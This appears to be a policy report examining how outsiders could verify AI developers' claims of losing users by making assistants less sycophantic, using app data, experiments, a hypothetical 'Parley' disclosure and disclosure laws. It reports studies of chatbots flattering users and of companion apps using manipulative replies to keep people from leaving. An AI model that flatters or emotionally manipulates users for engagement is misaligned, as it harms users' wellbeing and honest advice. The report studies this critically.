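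A synthetic control replaces the single rival with a weighted average of several, chosen so that the average followed Parley closely before the change. Suppose the best match is 50% app A, 30% app B and 20% app C, and Parley and all three apps start at 100. If the three apps are later at 104, 98 and 95, their weighted average is 100.4. If Parley is at 97, the estimated loss is 3.4%. The method can account for a shared holiday or a general boom in chatbots, but not for anything else that affected only Parley at the time of the change, such as a price rise or the new abilities that came with GPT-5.

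The best comparison would be with people who kept the old version. If a developer released a less flattering model in Canada six months before the United States, outsiders could compare the two countries, since people in both would see much the same news and advertising. When a developer changes its assistant everywhere at once, only users in its own holdout group keep the old version, so outsiders can compare the assistant only with rival products.

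Those rivals gain the users that the assistant loses. Suppose Parley loses 2% of its 1 million users and all 20,000 move to a rival that had 200,000. The rival grows by 10%, so a simple comparison would put Parley's loss at 12 points instead of 2. Users do move between assistants like this. *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that’s causing ChatGPT to lose out* (Greider, 2026), an article sponsored by Sensor Tower, reports that 6.4% of people with the ChatGPT app also have Claude's, and that visits to Claude straight after ChatGPT grew by nearly 50% between April and May 2026. Rivals also launch their own models and image tools, and no mixture of much smaller apps will follow ChatGPT closely for long.

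OpenAI's October 2026 update offers a better chance than most personality changes to measure the effect on usage, because free users got shorter, less flattering answers while paying subscribers mostly didn't. A firm that could identify ChatGPT subscribers in its panel could compare how each group's usage changed after the update. Both groups use the same product, though they may respond differently to a holiday or a rival's launch.

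### Did Claude's refusals bring in users?

Outside data can also show whether restraint brought a developer new business, which the developer would have to weigh against any loss. Anthropic publicised two refusals in early 2026, and Claude gained users after both, though neither refusal was a personality change.

During the Super Bowl on 8 February, Anthropic ran a commercial that promoted its refusal to put advertisements in Claude and mocked ChatGPT for carrying them. Ariel (2026) reports in *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* that Claude's average daily downloads rose from 62,000 before the commercial to 225,000 afterwards, according to estimates from the data firm Appfigures. The commercial clearly worked, but any amusing Super Bowl commercial might have brought in downloads. Anthropic also had to pay for the commercial, so refusing advertisements didn't bring in the downloads for free.

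Later that month, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. It lost its Pentagon contract on Friday 27 February, and OpenAI announced its own hours later. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude reached first place in the US App Store on 28 February. Gold put it at around 42nd in early February.

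Lee estimates that Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, and that on Monday 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. Lee also estimates that Claude's daily US users rose by about 27% over the three days to Sunday.

ChatGPT's losses are less clear. Its US uninstalls rose by 295% on the Saturday. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, that would mean about four in 1,000 did so. Lee also reports that ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% that day, but Saturdays are usually quieter than Fridays because some people use it mainly for work or school. Compared with the previous week, daily users were down by only 2%.

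Analysts disagree about why Claude rose. Lee linked the surge to the refusal. Apptopia (2026) mostly credited a better product and app-install campaigns, noting that Claude had been climbing since late January and that its churn had fallen by 20 percentage points over a seven-month period that was mostly before the dispute. On the day it lost the contract, Anthropic also introduced a tool for importing people's history from other chatbots. The dispute probably caused much of that weekend's jump, but the longer rise had several causes.

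Claude's gains lasted beyond the news coverage. According to Apptopia's monthly brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), Claude had about 4% of daily users among the top seven chatbot apps in February and 10% in March. In the brief published in May, Apptopia estimated that Claude's US share rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1%. ChatGPT's share had already been shrinking before the dispute.

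Downloads became a poor guide to Claude's business after April. Nelson (2026), in *Claude's App Revenue Is Up 2,500%*, cited Appfigures' estimates that worldwide downloads peaked at about 20 million in April and slipped to 18 million in May, while revenue kept rising. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026), cited estimates by the data firm AppMagic that downloads were 16.6 million in July and that revenue from Claude's phone apps rose from $7.5 million in January to $97.2 million in July. These figures leave out subscriptions bought on the web and sales to companies, which may be much larger.

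Nobody has measured how much of that increase came from the two refusals. If it was a tenth, they were bringing in about $9 million a month by July, which could offset a good deal of lost business. Anyone who counts the Pentagon contract as a sacrifice should also count the new subscribers.

A later gain offsets some of what a developer loses by refusing, but its motive depends on what it expected when it refused. Few people in February would have confidently predicted that a fight with the US government would put Claude at the top of the App Store. A developer that publicly refuses something similar now would know about Claude's rise, so its refusal would be weaker evidence of its motives.

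A less flattering assistant may not bring similar rewards. Both of Anthropic's refusals set it apart from OpenAI on an issue people already had opinions about. A change in an assistant's personality gets little publicity unless users hate it, as they did when they lost GPT-4o, and then the publicity tends to hurt the developer.

### What each source can settle

| Source | Can help confirm | Can help contradict | Can't address |
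|---|---|---|---|
| Store rankings | New downloads surged compared with other apps' | A claim that a publicised refusal put newcomers off | Whether existing users left |
| Download estimates | The rough size and date of a surge in new installs | A claim that a refusal brought no new interest | Retention, time spent and sales outside the app |
| Panel estimates of app use | A large change in daily users or time in the app | A claim that a large share of app users left within weeks | Small losses, use on computers and the cause of a change |
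| Web-traffic estimates | A large change in visits that outlasts the holidays | A claim that web use collapsed when visits held steady | Moves to an app, and why visits changed |
| Comparisons with rival products | A fall was much larger than the rest of the market's | A claim that a personality change caused a fall that rivals shared | How many users a rejected version would have kept |

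## Estimating the likely cost with outside experiments

Researchers can build a more flattering version of an assistant to help gauge how many users it would have kept, which traffic estimates can't show. They instruct one copy of a model to flatter people and another not to, randomly assign participants to the two, and measure how much each group wants to come back. If flattery barely affects this, a developer's claim to have lost a tenth of its users by removing flattery looks doubtful. A large effect would make the claim plausible, though the developer may still not have lost anyone.

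### Do people want to return to a flattering assistant?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments on relationship advice that Live Science described, and published them in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The three experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

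The average rating was 0.61 points higher for the flattering chatbot, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.88. In the other two experiments, where people read a single reply to an imagined quarrel, the gaps were 0.83 and 0.96.

Cheng and colleagues also express the 0.61 points as a 13% increase, meaning 13% of an average rating of about 4.7. A reader could mistake this for 13% more returning users. If the same people had answered on a scale from 0 to 6, the same gap would have been about 17%.

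The unflattering chatbot was also harsher than any assistant a developer would be likely to release to reduce sycophancy. According to a preprint of the paper under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), both chatbots ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers told the unflattering one to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from a dislike of being scolded rather than a liking for flattery.

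In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, some participants read warm, human-sounding replies and others read machine-like ones. The friendly tone had no significant effect on their willingness to use the assistant again, and only its verdict on the quarrel made a clear difference. A developer that makes its assistant cooler but just as agreeable might therefore lose few users. But reading one reply is a poor test of warmth, since the people who pleaded for GPT-4o's return had talked to it for months.

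In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels, and then chose which they would most want to keep talking to. The flattering one was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

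That is a clear preference, but 45.4% of people chose one of the others. Nobody gave up anything by choosing, either. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's new manner can't pick the old one from a set of three options, and moving to a rival may mean giving up a subscription and years of saved conversations.

In a longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot talked to it about personal matters every other day for three weeks. People generally preferred to discuss such matters with friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. Participants also felt more understood over time, and this feeling grew faster with the flattering chatbot, so its appeal evidently didn't fade within three weeks. But the researchers scheduled the conversations,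 so the experiment can't show who would have come back unprompted.

Flattery may matter outside personal advice too. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested assistants on everyday tasks and found that, on a 5-point scale, people rated an objective assistant 0.64 points lower for satisfaction than the ordinary version. The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic, so this comparison is closer to what a developer does when it removes flattery. Participants also rated the objective assistant 0.78 points lower for respect, so they may have disliked its bluntness as much as its honesty.

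### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Researchers can also measure what people do. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied apps that offer chatbots as friends or partners. They sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps. Five of the apps sometimes replied with an attempt to keep the user from leaving, on average 37% of the time. Character.AI did so 26.5% of the time, and the sixth app, which was designed for wellness, never did.

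They then had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a polite farewell or one of five clinging replies, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using it. The control in that experiment was a plainer farewell.

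| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Inclination to quit the app |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint of something still to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claim to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

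De Freitas and colleagues report that clinging replies to a user's goodbye raised engagement afterward by up to 14 times, but the most effective reply added only 82 seconds. The people who stayed weren't necessarily enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave.

The effect on an app's total time would be smaller still, because most conversations contain no goodbye. The researchers found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets. Suppose Parley's users have one 12-minute conversation a day and say goodbye in 15% of them. A reply that added 82 seconds to each goodbye would lengthen the average conversation by about 12 seconds, or less than 2%. Removing that reply would reduce the total time people spend on Parley by about the same percentage.

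The right-hand column suggests that Parley might even gain users by removing some of these replies. Claiming to exist only for the user kept people talking longer, but it also made them much more inclined to quit. A developer that dropped this claim could truthfully report a loss of minutes while its retention improved. Hinting at something still to say kept people talking longest and did not make them significantly more inclined to quit, so removing it would cause a real but small loss of time.

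### A companion app's retention test from 2023

None of these experiments recorded whether people came back on later days of their own accord. Chai Research recorded this in tests on its companion app, which Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Commercial developers rarely publish such results.

The chatbot, a small model by today's standards, wrote four replies to each message. A second model scored them, and the user saw the one with the highest score. The company trained three versions of this scoring model. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. The company gave new users, in groups of at least 10,000, a chatbot with one of the three scoring models or with none, and tracked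 them for 30 days.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Retention here means the share of new users who opened the app on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

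The choice of replies clearly affected whether people came back. Conversation length was a poor guide to retention, since the scoring model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. An outside experiment that measures only how long people talk could therefore rank two versions of an assistant in the wrong order.

The results are weaker evidence about flattery, because Chai selected whatever replies kept people talking or satisfied them, and some of those may just have been better written. The company also reported only relative changes. A 30% improvement could mean a rise from 5% to 6.5% or from 20% to 26%, and the second rise would represent four times as many people. The paper is unfinished in places, with "X%" where some figures should be.

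It does show that delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by about 3%, and a two-second delay by about 6%. When a developer releases a less flattering model that also answers faster, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, the faster replies could hide some of the loss from the change in personality.

The gains in retention also grew over the 30 days. *Blending Is All You Need*, a follow-up on the Chai app from 2024, gives a way to describe such growth. It compares the time spent by two groups, counting people who have left as spending none, and assumes that each group's time declines along a curve:

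E = α × t^γ

Here E is engagement on day t, α is its starting level and γ sets how fast it declines. Suppose two versions start at the same level, but γ is 0.05 higher for one of them. By day 30, users of that version spend 30^0.05 ≈ 1.19 times as long in the app as users of the other. A one-day experiment would have missed this 19% difference.

### From a rating to a range of lost users

Suppose Parley's makers say that a less flattering update lowered monthly retention by 2 percentage points, and an outsider wants to know whether this is plausible. The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues is a reasonable place to start. The outsider has to convert its result into a number of people, then adjust for each way the experiment differs from Parley. The inputs below are illustrative, except for the experimental result.

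We can convert the ratings into percentages of people who intend to return. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 2 points for individual ratings. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, and a rating of 5 or more counts as intending to return, then about 54% of people would intend to return to the unflattering chatbot and 66% to the flattering one, a gap of 12 percentage points. The ends of the confidence interval give gaps of about 6 and 17 points.

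**People don't always do what they say.** The participants were also paid $4 for a 20-minute survey, so they would have finished the conversation whether or not they liked the chatbot. Real customers have habits that keep them using a product they have started to dislike. Some also have attachments that a stranger doesn't form in an eight-turn chat. To allow for this, the estimate assumes that 10% to 50% of the stated gap would appear in actual behaviour.

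**The outsider can scale the experiment's effect down to the size of the update.** This requires giving the same prompts to both of the experiment's chatbots and to Parley's assistant before and after the update. Suppose the flattering chatbot takes the user's side 90% of the time and the unflattering one 10%, a difference of 80 points. If Parley's update lowers its rate from 50% to 34%, a difference of 16 points, the update is a fifth as large as the experimental contrast. The effect on whether users return may not shrink in proportion, so a range of 10% to 40% of the experimental effect is safer.

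**The estimate should count only the users the change affects.** The experiment was about quarrels, so someone who uses Parley to fix spreadsheets may hardly notice the change. This estimate assumes that between 10% and 50% of users ask for personal advice often enough to care.

One conversation can't show how the effect changes over months. It might halve as people get used to the assistant's new personality, or triple as small disappointments add up.

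| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in stated intention to return | 6 points | 17 points |
| Share of the gap that appears in behaviour | 10% | 50% |
| Size of the update relative to the experiment | 10% | 40% |
| Share of users affected | 10% | 50% |
| Change over months | × 0.5 | × 3 |
| **Loss of monthly retention** | **0.003 points** | **5.1 points** |

Multiplying down each column gives the bottom row. For a product with 1 million users, the loss could range from 30 to 51,000 people.

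The five inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If their errors are unrelated, combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a narrower range of about 0.02 to 0.7 percentage points, with a middle value of 0.12, or 1,200 people per million. But the errors might well be related. People who rely on an assistant for advice may also be more likely to act on what they say and more sensitive to a small change.

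The claimed loss of 2 points is about three times the top of the narrower range but well within the wider one. It is therefore surprising but possible, which is a good reason to ask Parley's makers for their test results. A claimed loss of 10 points would be outside both ranges. A claimed loss of 0.3 points would fit both, but this would not show that the loss happened, since an invented claim of 0.3 points would fit equally well.

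This method multiplies positive numbers, so its result can never be a gain. It therefore assumes that flattery attracts people, which may not be true for some users and some traits, as the clinging goodbyes suggest. The low end of the range should extend below zero, especially for an assistant that people use mostly for coding.

### Evidence that should change the estimate

A large enough experiment that found no effect on whether users return would count against a developer's claim. Suppose researchers give 10,000 people free use of an assistant for three months, assign half to a flattering version and half to a neutral one, and pay them only for answering surveys, not for coming back. At the end, 60.2% of the first group and 60.0% of the second are still using it. The margin of error is about 1.9 points, so the results are compatible with the neutral version losing up to 2.1 points. They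 would be hard to reconcile with a claimed loss of 5 points from a similar change, but they couldn't rule out a loss of 1 point. Few outside researchers could afford the hundreds of thousands of participants needed to detect a loss of half a point.

A finding that personality doesn't affect how often people return is more convincing when the experiment changed the personality a lot. If people return just as often to a chatbot that scolds them as to one that takes their side, a mild reduction in praise is unlikely to have driven many away. The researchers would still need to test the kinds of use that matter, because people asking for help with code might tolerate a manner that people asking about a divorce would not.

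A large effect in a different kind of product should add little to a claim's credibility. Chai's 30% improvement in retention came from new users of an entertainment app and a system built to hold their attention. The figure can't be applied directly to Parley, because raising Parley's 80% monthly retention by 30% would give 104%. Comparing odds avoids this problem. If Chai's retention rose from 10% to 13%, the odds of a user returning rose by about a third, and the same increase in odds would take Parley from 80% to about 84%. That result is possible, but it still assumes that someone who opens Parley to draft a letter behaves like someone who opens Chai to talk to a fictional character.

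Evidence from the same product deserves much more weight, even when it is vague. OpenAI employees who described HH, the flattering GPT-4o update, didn't say how much it affected daily return, but they were describing real ChatGPT users, so their account is better evidence that ChatGPT's manner affects return than a precise figure from a companion app. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues deserve a weight between these two. They used a model that also ran ChatGPT, but they showed only that people said they would come back, which is not enough to support the paper's statement that sycophancy "drives engagement".

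## What a useful disclosure would contain

A developer could replace such estimates by publishing one of its own A/B tests. One page would be enough to report the change, the baseline, the metric and its definition, the number of people tested, the effect and its margin of error, the duration, the results for different kinds of users, and the other tests run on the same decision.

### A specimen and its misleading twin

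Suppose Parley's makers have released version B, which flatters less, and rejected candidate A. The middle column below is a disclosure they could publish. The right-hand column describes the same release using only true statements, chosen to make the sacrifice look as large as possible.

| Item | Useful disclosure | Misleading but literally true |
|---|---|---|
| Change | On 1 June we released version B, which took the user's side in 34% of our test quarrels. Candidate A did so in 50%. | We made Parley more honest, and it cost us users. |
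| Baseline | Candidate A had the same abilities and speed and had passed our launch review. | We turned down a more popular alternative. |
| Metric | We counted everyone assigned to a version who opened Parley at least once in the last 28 days of the test. | We looked at how many people left. |
| Sample | We assigned 40,000 existing users to each version at random. | We ran a randomised test on 80,000 people. |
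| Duration | The test ran for 12 weeks, as we had planned. | Not mentioned |
| Overall effect | 70.0% still used B and 71.0% still used A, a loss of 1.0 point (95% interval: 0.4 to 1.6). | Not mentioned |
| Subgroups | Among people who often ask for personal advice (8,000 per version), 76% still used B and 80% still used A, a loss of 4.0 points (2.7 to 5.3). Among everyone else, the figures were 68.50% and 68.75%, which could mean anything from a 1.0-point loss to a 0.5-point gain. | People who come to us for advice were 20% more likely to leave. |
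| Other tests | In a two-week pilot with 5,000 people per version, 1.0 point more came back to B (margin of error 1.4). In a 12-week test on new users, with 10,000 per version, 0.2 points fewer did (margin 1.4). | Not mentioned |

The 20% figure is correct for people who ask for advice. Of these, 24% left version B and 20% left candidate A, so the rate for B was 20% higher. But they were only 16,000 of the 80,000 people in the test. Among all users, 30% left B and 29% left A, a relative increase of about 3%, so a reader who applied the 20% to everyone would overestimate the effect about sixfold. Mentioning the 80,000 people makes this mistake more likely.

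The useful disclosure lets a reader work out the loss for the whole product. If all of Parley's 1 million users reacted like those in the test, about 10,000 fewer would still be using it after 12 weeks, with an interval of 4,000 to 16,000. Subscription revenue and computing costs would be worth adding, but they would be hard to interpret without the number of people lost.

The developer should sort users into subgroups by what they did before the test. Sorting them by their conversations during the test could give misleading results, because a less flattering assistant may discourage people from asking for advice. The people still asking it for advice would then be those who minded the change least.

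Developers should also say whether users could undo the change. ChatGPT users can now choose among several personalities, and a Parley user who disliked version B might switch back to a friendlier setting. If 6,000 of the 40,000 people did that, the test would measure the effect of changing the default, which is probably smaller than the effect of taking the old manner away. Both effects are reasonable to measure, but a developer shouldn't claim to have given up users who switched back to the old manner.

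### What OpenAI has already published

OpenAI has published sensitive figures about its users before. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations suggesting a heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The post also reported that an update had made answers that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted 65% to 80% less common.

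The model's behaviour is fairly well documented. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 on the same tests, with the score for handling emotional reliance rising from 0.507 to 0.976. It warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

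This would fill in the first row of the specimen, which describes the change itself. It wouldn't show whether people who had become attached to ChatGPT used it less after the update. OpenAI could find out by keeping some of them on the old model, but it would then be giving people in distress answers it knew were worse, possibly for months. A short test before release would be easier to defend, and the developer should explain why it didn't run a longer one.

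Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, wrote about these figures in the New York Times the day after they came out. He objected that OpenAI had published them without the rates for earlier months, so readers couldn't tell whether things were improving. He wanted companies to prove their safety claims, and suggested that OpenAI report its mental health measures on a fixed schedule, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do with reports about their platforms.

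A fixed schedule would stop a company from reporting only in good quarters. It would suit Adler's purpose well, because someone worried about harm mainly wants to know whether the harm is becoming rarer. It would be less useful for checking a claim of lost users, because quarterly figures can't show how many users a rejected version of the assistant would have kept. Regular reports should therefore include the A/B test behind each big personality change, along with the totals.

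OpenAI has also described test results without giving numbers. In a post about "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, OpenAI said that testing had found "no meaningful user preference" between answers with and without them. This suggests that the feature did little to put people off, but readers can't tell how large a difference OpenAI would have considered meaningful. If 1,000 people had each compared one pair of answers, a 52% to 48% split could easily have arisen by chance. A true split of that size could still matter to a product with hundreds of millions of users.

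*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by OpenAI staff and outside economists, is the closest OpenAI has come to publishing retention data. It groups users by when they signed up and charts how many messages each group sent over time. People who joined earlier sent more, and use grew within every group. The charts show an index, which let OpenAI share the trend without revealing the actual number of messages.

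The chart for each group shows messages per weekly active user, an average that can rise just because light users have left. A chart of the share of each group still active would have been more useful for judging a claim of lost users. OpenAI must have had the data, since it had to identify active users to calculate the averages.

### Minnesota's law and the Kids Online Safety Act

Legislators have tried to make social media companies publish usage figures. The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), passed in 2024 and in force since 1 July 2025, goes furthest. It requires a platform to post usage statistics, including time spent, for account holders at eight points from the 10th percentile to the 99.9th. The platform must also describe every product experiment it has run on 1,000 or more users.

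The percentiles have an advantage over an average per active user because they cover all account holders, including people who have stopped opening the app, whose time counts as zero. The 99th percentile could also show whether a small group uses a product for many hours a day, which an average would hide. But the section doesn't specify whether time spent is measured per day or per month, or how often a platform must update its figures, so two platforms could both comply and still publish figures that can't be compared.

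Parley's test would easily pass the law's threshold of 1,000 users. If the law applied to Parley, its makers would have to describe both versions of the assistant, so outsiders would learn that candidate A had existed. But the makers would not have to publish the 1.0-point loss, because the results the law requires are about how much people viewed or engaged with content that they considered high or low in quality, that matched or went against their stated preferences, or that broke the platform's rules. Adding retention to that list would take a few words and make the law far more useful for judging sacrifices.

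The law probably doesn't cover ChatGPT or Claude as most people use them. The Minnesota Legislature's *Definitions* requires a social media platform to let account holders create, share and view content made by users, for a substantial purpose such as social interaction. But an assistant writes most of what its users read. The state would have a stronger case against Character.AI, where people make characters and share them with one another.

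NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued to block the law the day before it took effect. The judge had not ruled by the end of April 2026, according to MPR News' *Tech industry sues to stop Minnesota’s social media health warning law* (2026), a report on a separate lawsuit. Law360's *NetChoice v. Ellison* (2025) lists the case number as 0:25-cv-02741. In 2026 the legislature amended the disclosure rules through *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, which keeps the clauses on statistics and experiments. From July 2027, platforms must also explain how they estimate users' ages.

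Versions of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require large platforms to report each year how many minors they know use them, and the mean and median time those minors spend on them per day, week and month. The Senate passed a version in 2024, but the House did not. In May 2026 a group of state attorneys general was still urging Congress to adopt the Senate's text, according to *Attorney General Ellison and bipartisan coalition oppose KIDS Act* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

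Such reports would have helped measure the effect of Character.AI's age limit, which began in late November 2025. The figures for 2025 would have come almost entirely from before the limit and those for 2026 from after it, so a collapse in the time teenagers spent there would have been obvious. The mean and median would leave out anyone who never came back in 2026, so readers would also need the number of minors. Teenagers who had given a false age would be missing from both years. The duty would apply only to large platforms that mainly host users' own content, which probably excludes ordinary assistants.

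### Statements that carry a penalty

A figure is more credible if the developer would be punished for making it up. On 11 September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner but not Anthropic, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC asked how they make money from users' engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. A company can't simply ignore such an order, and a deliberately false answer can be a crime.

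The public may see little of the companies' answers. The law bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the agency usually releases a staff report that combines several companies' answers. The FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029, after the developers had replaced the assistants it described.

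For decades, the FTC has required American advertisers to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before they run the advertisement. A company that advertises that "tests show" something must have tests that show it. A company that advertised "we gave up 1% of our users to make Parley more honest" would therefore need a test like the one in the specimen.

Under this policy, the FTC acts only on claims likely to affect what consumers buy or do, and an executive's remark in a long interview may not count as advertising. Companies also don't have to publish their evidence. Liability for false claims can make developers more honest, but it can also make them vaguer. Only objective claims need support, so a cautious lawyer would change the slogan to "we put honesty before growth", which no test could contradict.

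Companies have less freedom to do this in a prospectus. A company that offers shares to the American public must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in a document that includes the prospectus. If that document contains a false statement that matters to investors, or omits something needed to keep it from misleading them, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. SEC guidance from 2020 also asks companies that report a performance measure to define it, explain how they calculate it and say why it is useful to investors.

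No rule requires a company to report retention, so it can report only totals such as weekly users and revenue, which can hide a loss. Companies also often warn investors that they may put users or the long term first. Google's founders said in a letter with its 2004 prospectus that they would sacrifice short-term results when they thought this served shareholders in the long run. Such a warning protects the company if earnings disappoint, but it doesn't show that the company has ever given anything up.

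A prospectus from OpenAI or Anthropic would define an active user, which would show whether the count includes people who use the assistant without logging in. Its discussion of results might also attribute a fall in usage to a particular decision. A sentence such as "changes to our model's personality reduced weekly users by 1%" would be much stronger evidence there than in an interview. A warning that "changes to our models may reduce engagement" would add almost nothing. Readers can check the SEC's public database for the document itself, because a news report that a company "has filed" may refer to a confidential draft that outsiders can't see.

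In 2021, Twitter agreed to pay $809.5 million to settle a lawsuit by shareholders who said it had misled them about how engaged its users were. Twitter denied wrongdoing. Parley's makers could similarly mislead investors by blaming their own decision to change the assistant for losses that a better rival had caused. Investors would expect the losses to stop once the changes were complete, but the losses might continue.

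### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have several objections to publishing such figures, and some of them are good.

Trade secrets are the most obvious concern. NetChoice (2025) argues that Minnesota's law takes companies' trade secrets without paying for them. Its associate director of litigation, Paul Taske, told The Minnesota Star Tribune for *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025) that publishing algorithms could help bad actors and make American companies less competitive. That worry is reasonable for a ranking algorithm, which a rival could copy, but a rival that learned version B retained 1.0 point fewer users than candidate A would still not know how to build either.

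The retention levels are more sensitive than the difference between them. Rivals and investors would like to know that 71% of Parley's users were still active after 12 weeks. Parley's developer could publish only the loss of 1.0 point and its interval, wait six months before doing so, and show the levels to approved researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives such researchers access to some data from very large platforms. Withholding the levels makes the loss harder to judge, since losing 1 point is worse for a product that retains 10% of its users than for one that retains 70%. Publishing a rounded range, such as "between 65% and 75%", would solve most of that problem.

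Publication could also teach rivals that flattery works. If a developer reports losing 4 points among people who ask for advice, competitors learn how to attract those users. Large competitors would learn little because they can run their own tests, but a small company might be tempted to try flattery. This is a fair reason to leave out the details of how candidate A flattered people, but a weaker reason to withhold the size of the loss, because Chai published much larger effects on retention in 2023.

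Users' privacy is easier to protect. A retention rate for 8,000 people reveals nothing about any one of them, but a rate for the 12 users who discussed a rare illness might, so a developer should set a minimum group size. *How People Use ChatGPT*, which matched users to data on their jobs, reported those results only for groups of at least 100 people. Sorting private conversations to find out who asks for advice is a greater intrusion than publishing the rates. If the sorting is automated, no employee has to read the conversations, but some users will still dislike it, and a developer could reasonably decide to publish only the overall result.

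### Can a government require the figures?

In the United States, a law that makes companies publish information may violate the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. MLex's *NetChoice sues Minnesota over social media disclosure law* (2025) quotes NetChoice's claim that the state's law "weaponizes transparency to compel speech". Courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, such as the calories in a meal, but they have disagreed about whether disclosures by social media companies qualify.

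A California law would have required platforms to publish how many minors used them each year, how many of those had a parent's consent for personalised feeds, and how many had certain protective settings turned on. Judge Edward Davila blocked that requirement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part & Den. in Part Mot. for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). He reasoned that the numbers were not commercial speech, partly because they concerned "how users behave on those platforms" and not the quality of the features. He therefore applied the strictest test, which the requirement failed because he saw no reason why publishing the counts would protect minors.

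His order was preliminary, and he stressed that the record was thin. An appeals court ruled on the same law in September 2025, but according to Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice LLC v. Bonta*, the court was reviewing the parts he had declined to block.

In August 2026 a New York judge, John Cronan, ruled more favorably on disclosure, dismissing a lawsuit by X, formerly Twitter, against a state law that requires platforms to disclose how they monitor hate speech, disinformation and similar content (Stempel, 2026). According to Mondaq's *S.D.N.Y. Upholds New York’s Social Media Content Moderation Disclosure Law*, he reasoned that whether a company has a policy is a matter of fact, even if the policy is controversial, and noted that the law required platforms to disclose their existing policies but not their reasons for them. A federal appeals court had struck down a nearly identical California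 law in 2024, so the Supreme Court may eventually have to decide.

Under the New York reasoning, a law requiring the results of an A/B test would have a decent chance of being upheld, since a loss of 1.0 point is as factual as a calorie count. A law requiring the developer to explain why it rejected candidate A would be harder to defend, because that comes closer to making it disclose its reasons and opinions. The California order is a problem for both laws. Retention is a fact about how users behave, and a judge could ask, as Davila did, how publishing it would protect anybody. The state could reply that the difference in retention between two versions describes the product, because the product caused it. Minnesota is in a different federal circuit from New York and California, so a judge there wouldn't have to follow either decision.

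A narrower law that required the evidence only from developers that advertise having sacrificed users or usage would avoid much of this trouble. Regulators already expect advertisers to have evidence for their claims, and this law would also require them to publish it. Voluntary disclosure doesn't raise the constitutional question, so the First Amendment can't explain why a developer that wants credit for a sacrifice hasn't published its figures.

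### Pressure to raise a published number

A company that publishes a number usually comes under pressure to improve it. If all makers of assistants published monthly retention, journalists would rank them and investors would ask why Parley was third. Parley's makers might then restore the flattery to reach second place, so publishing retention could cause the behaviour that critics of flattery wanted to prevent.

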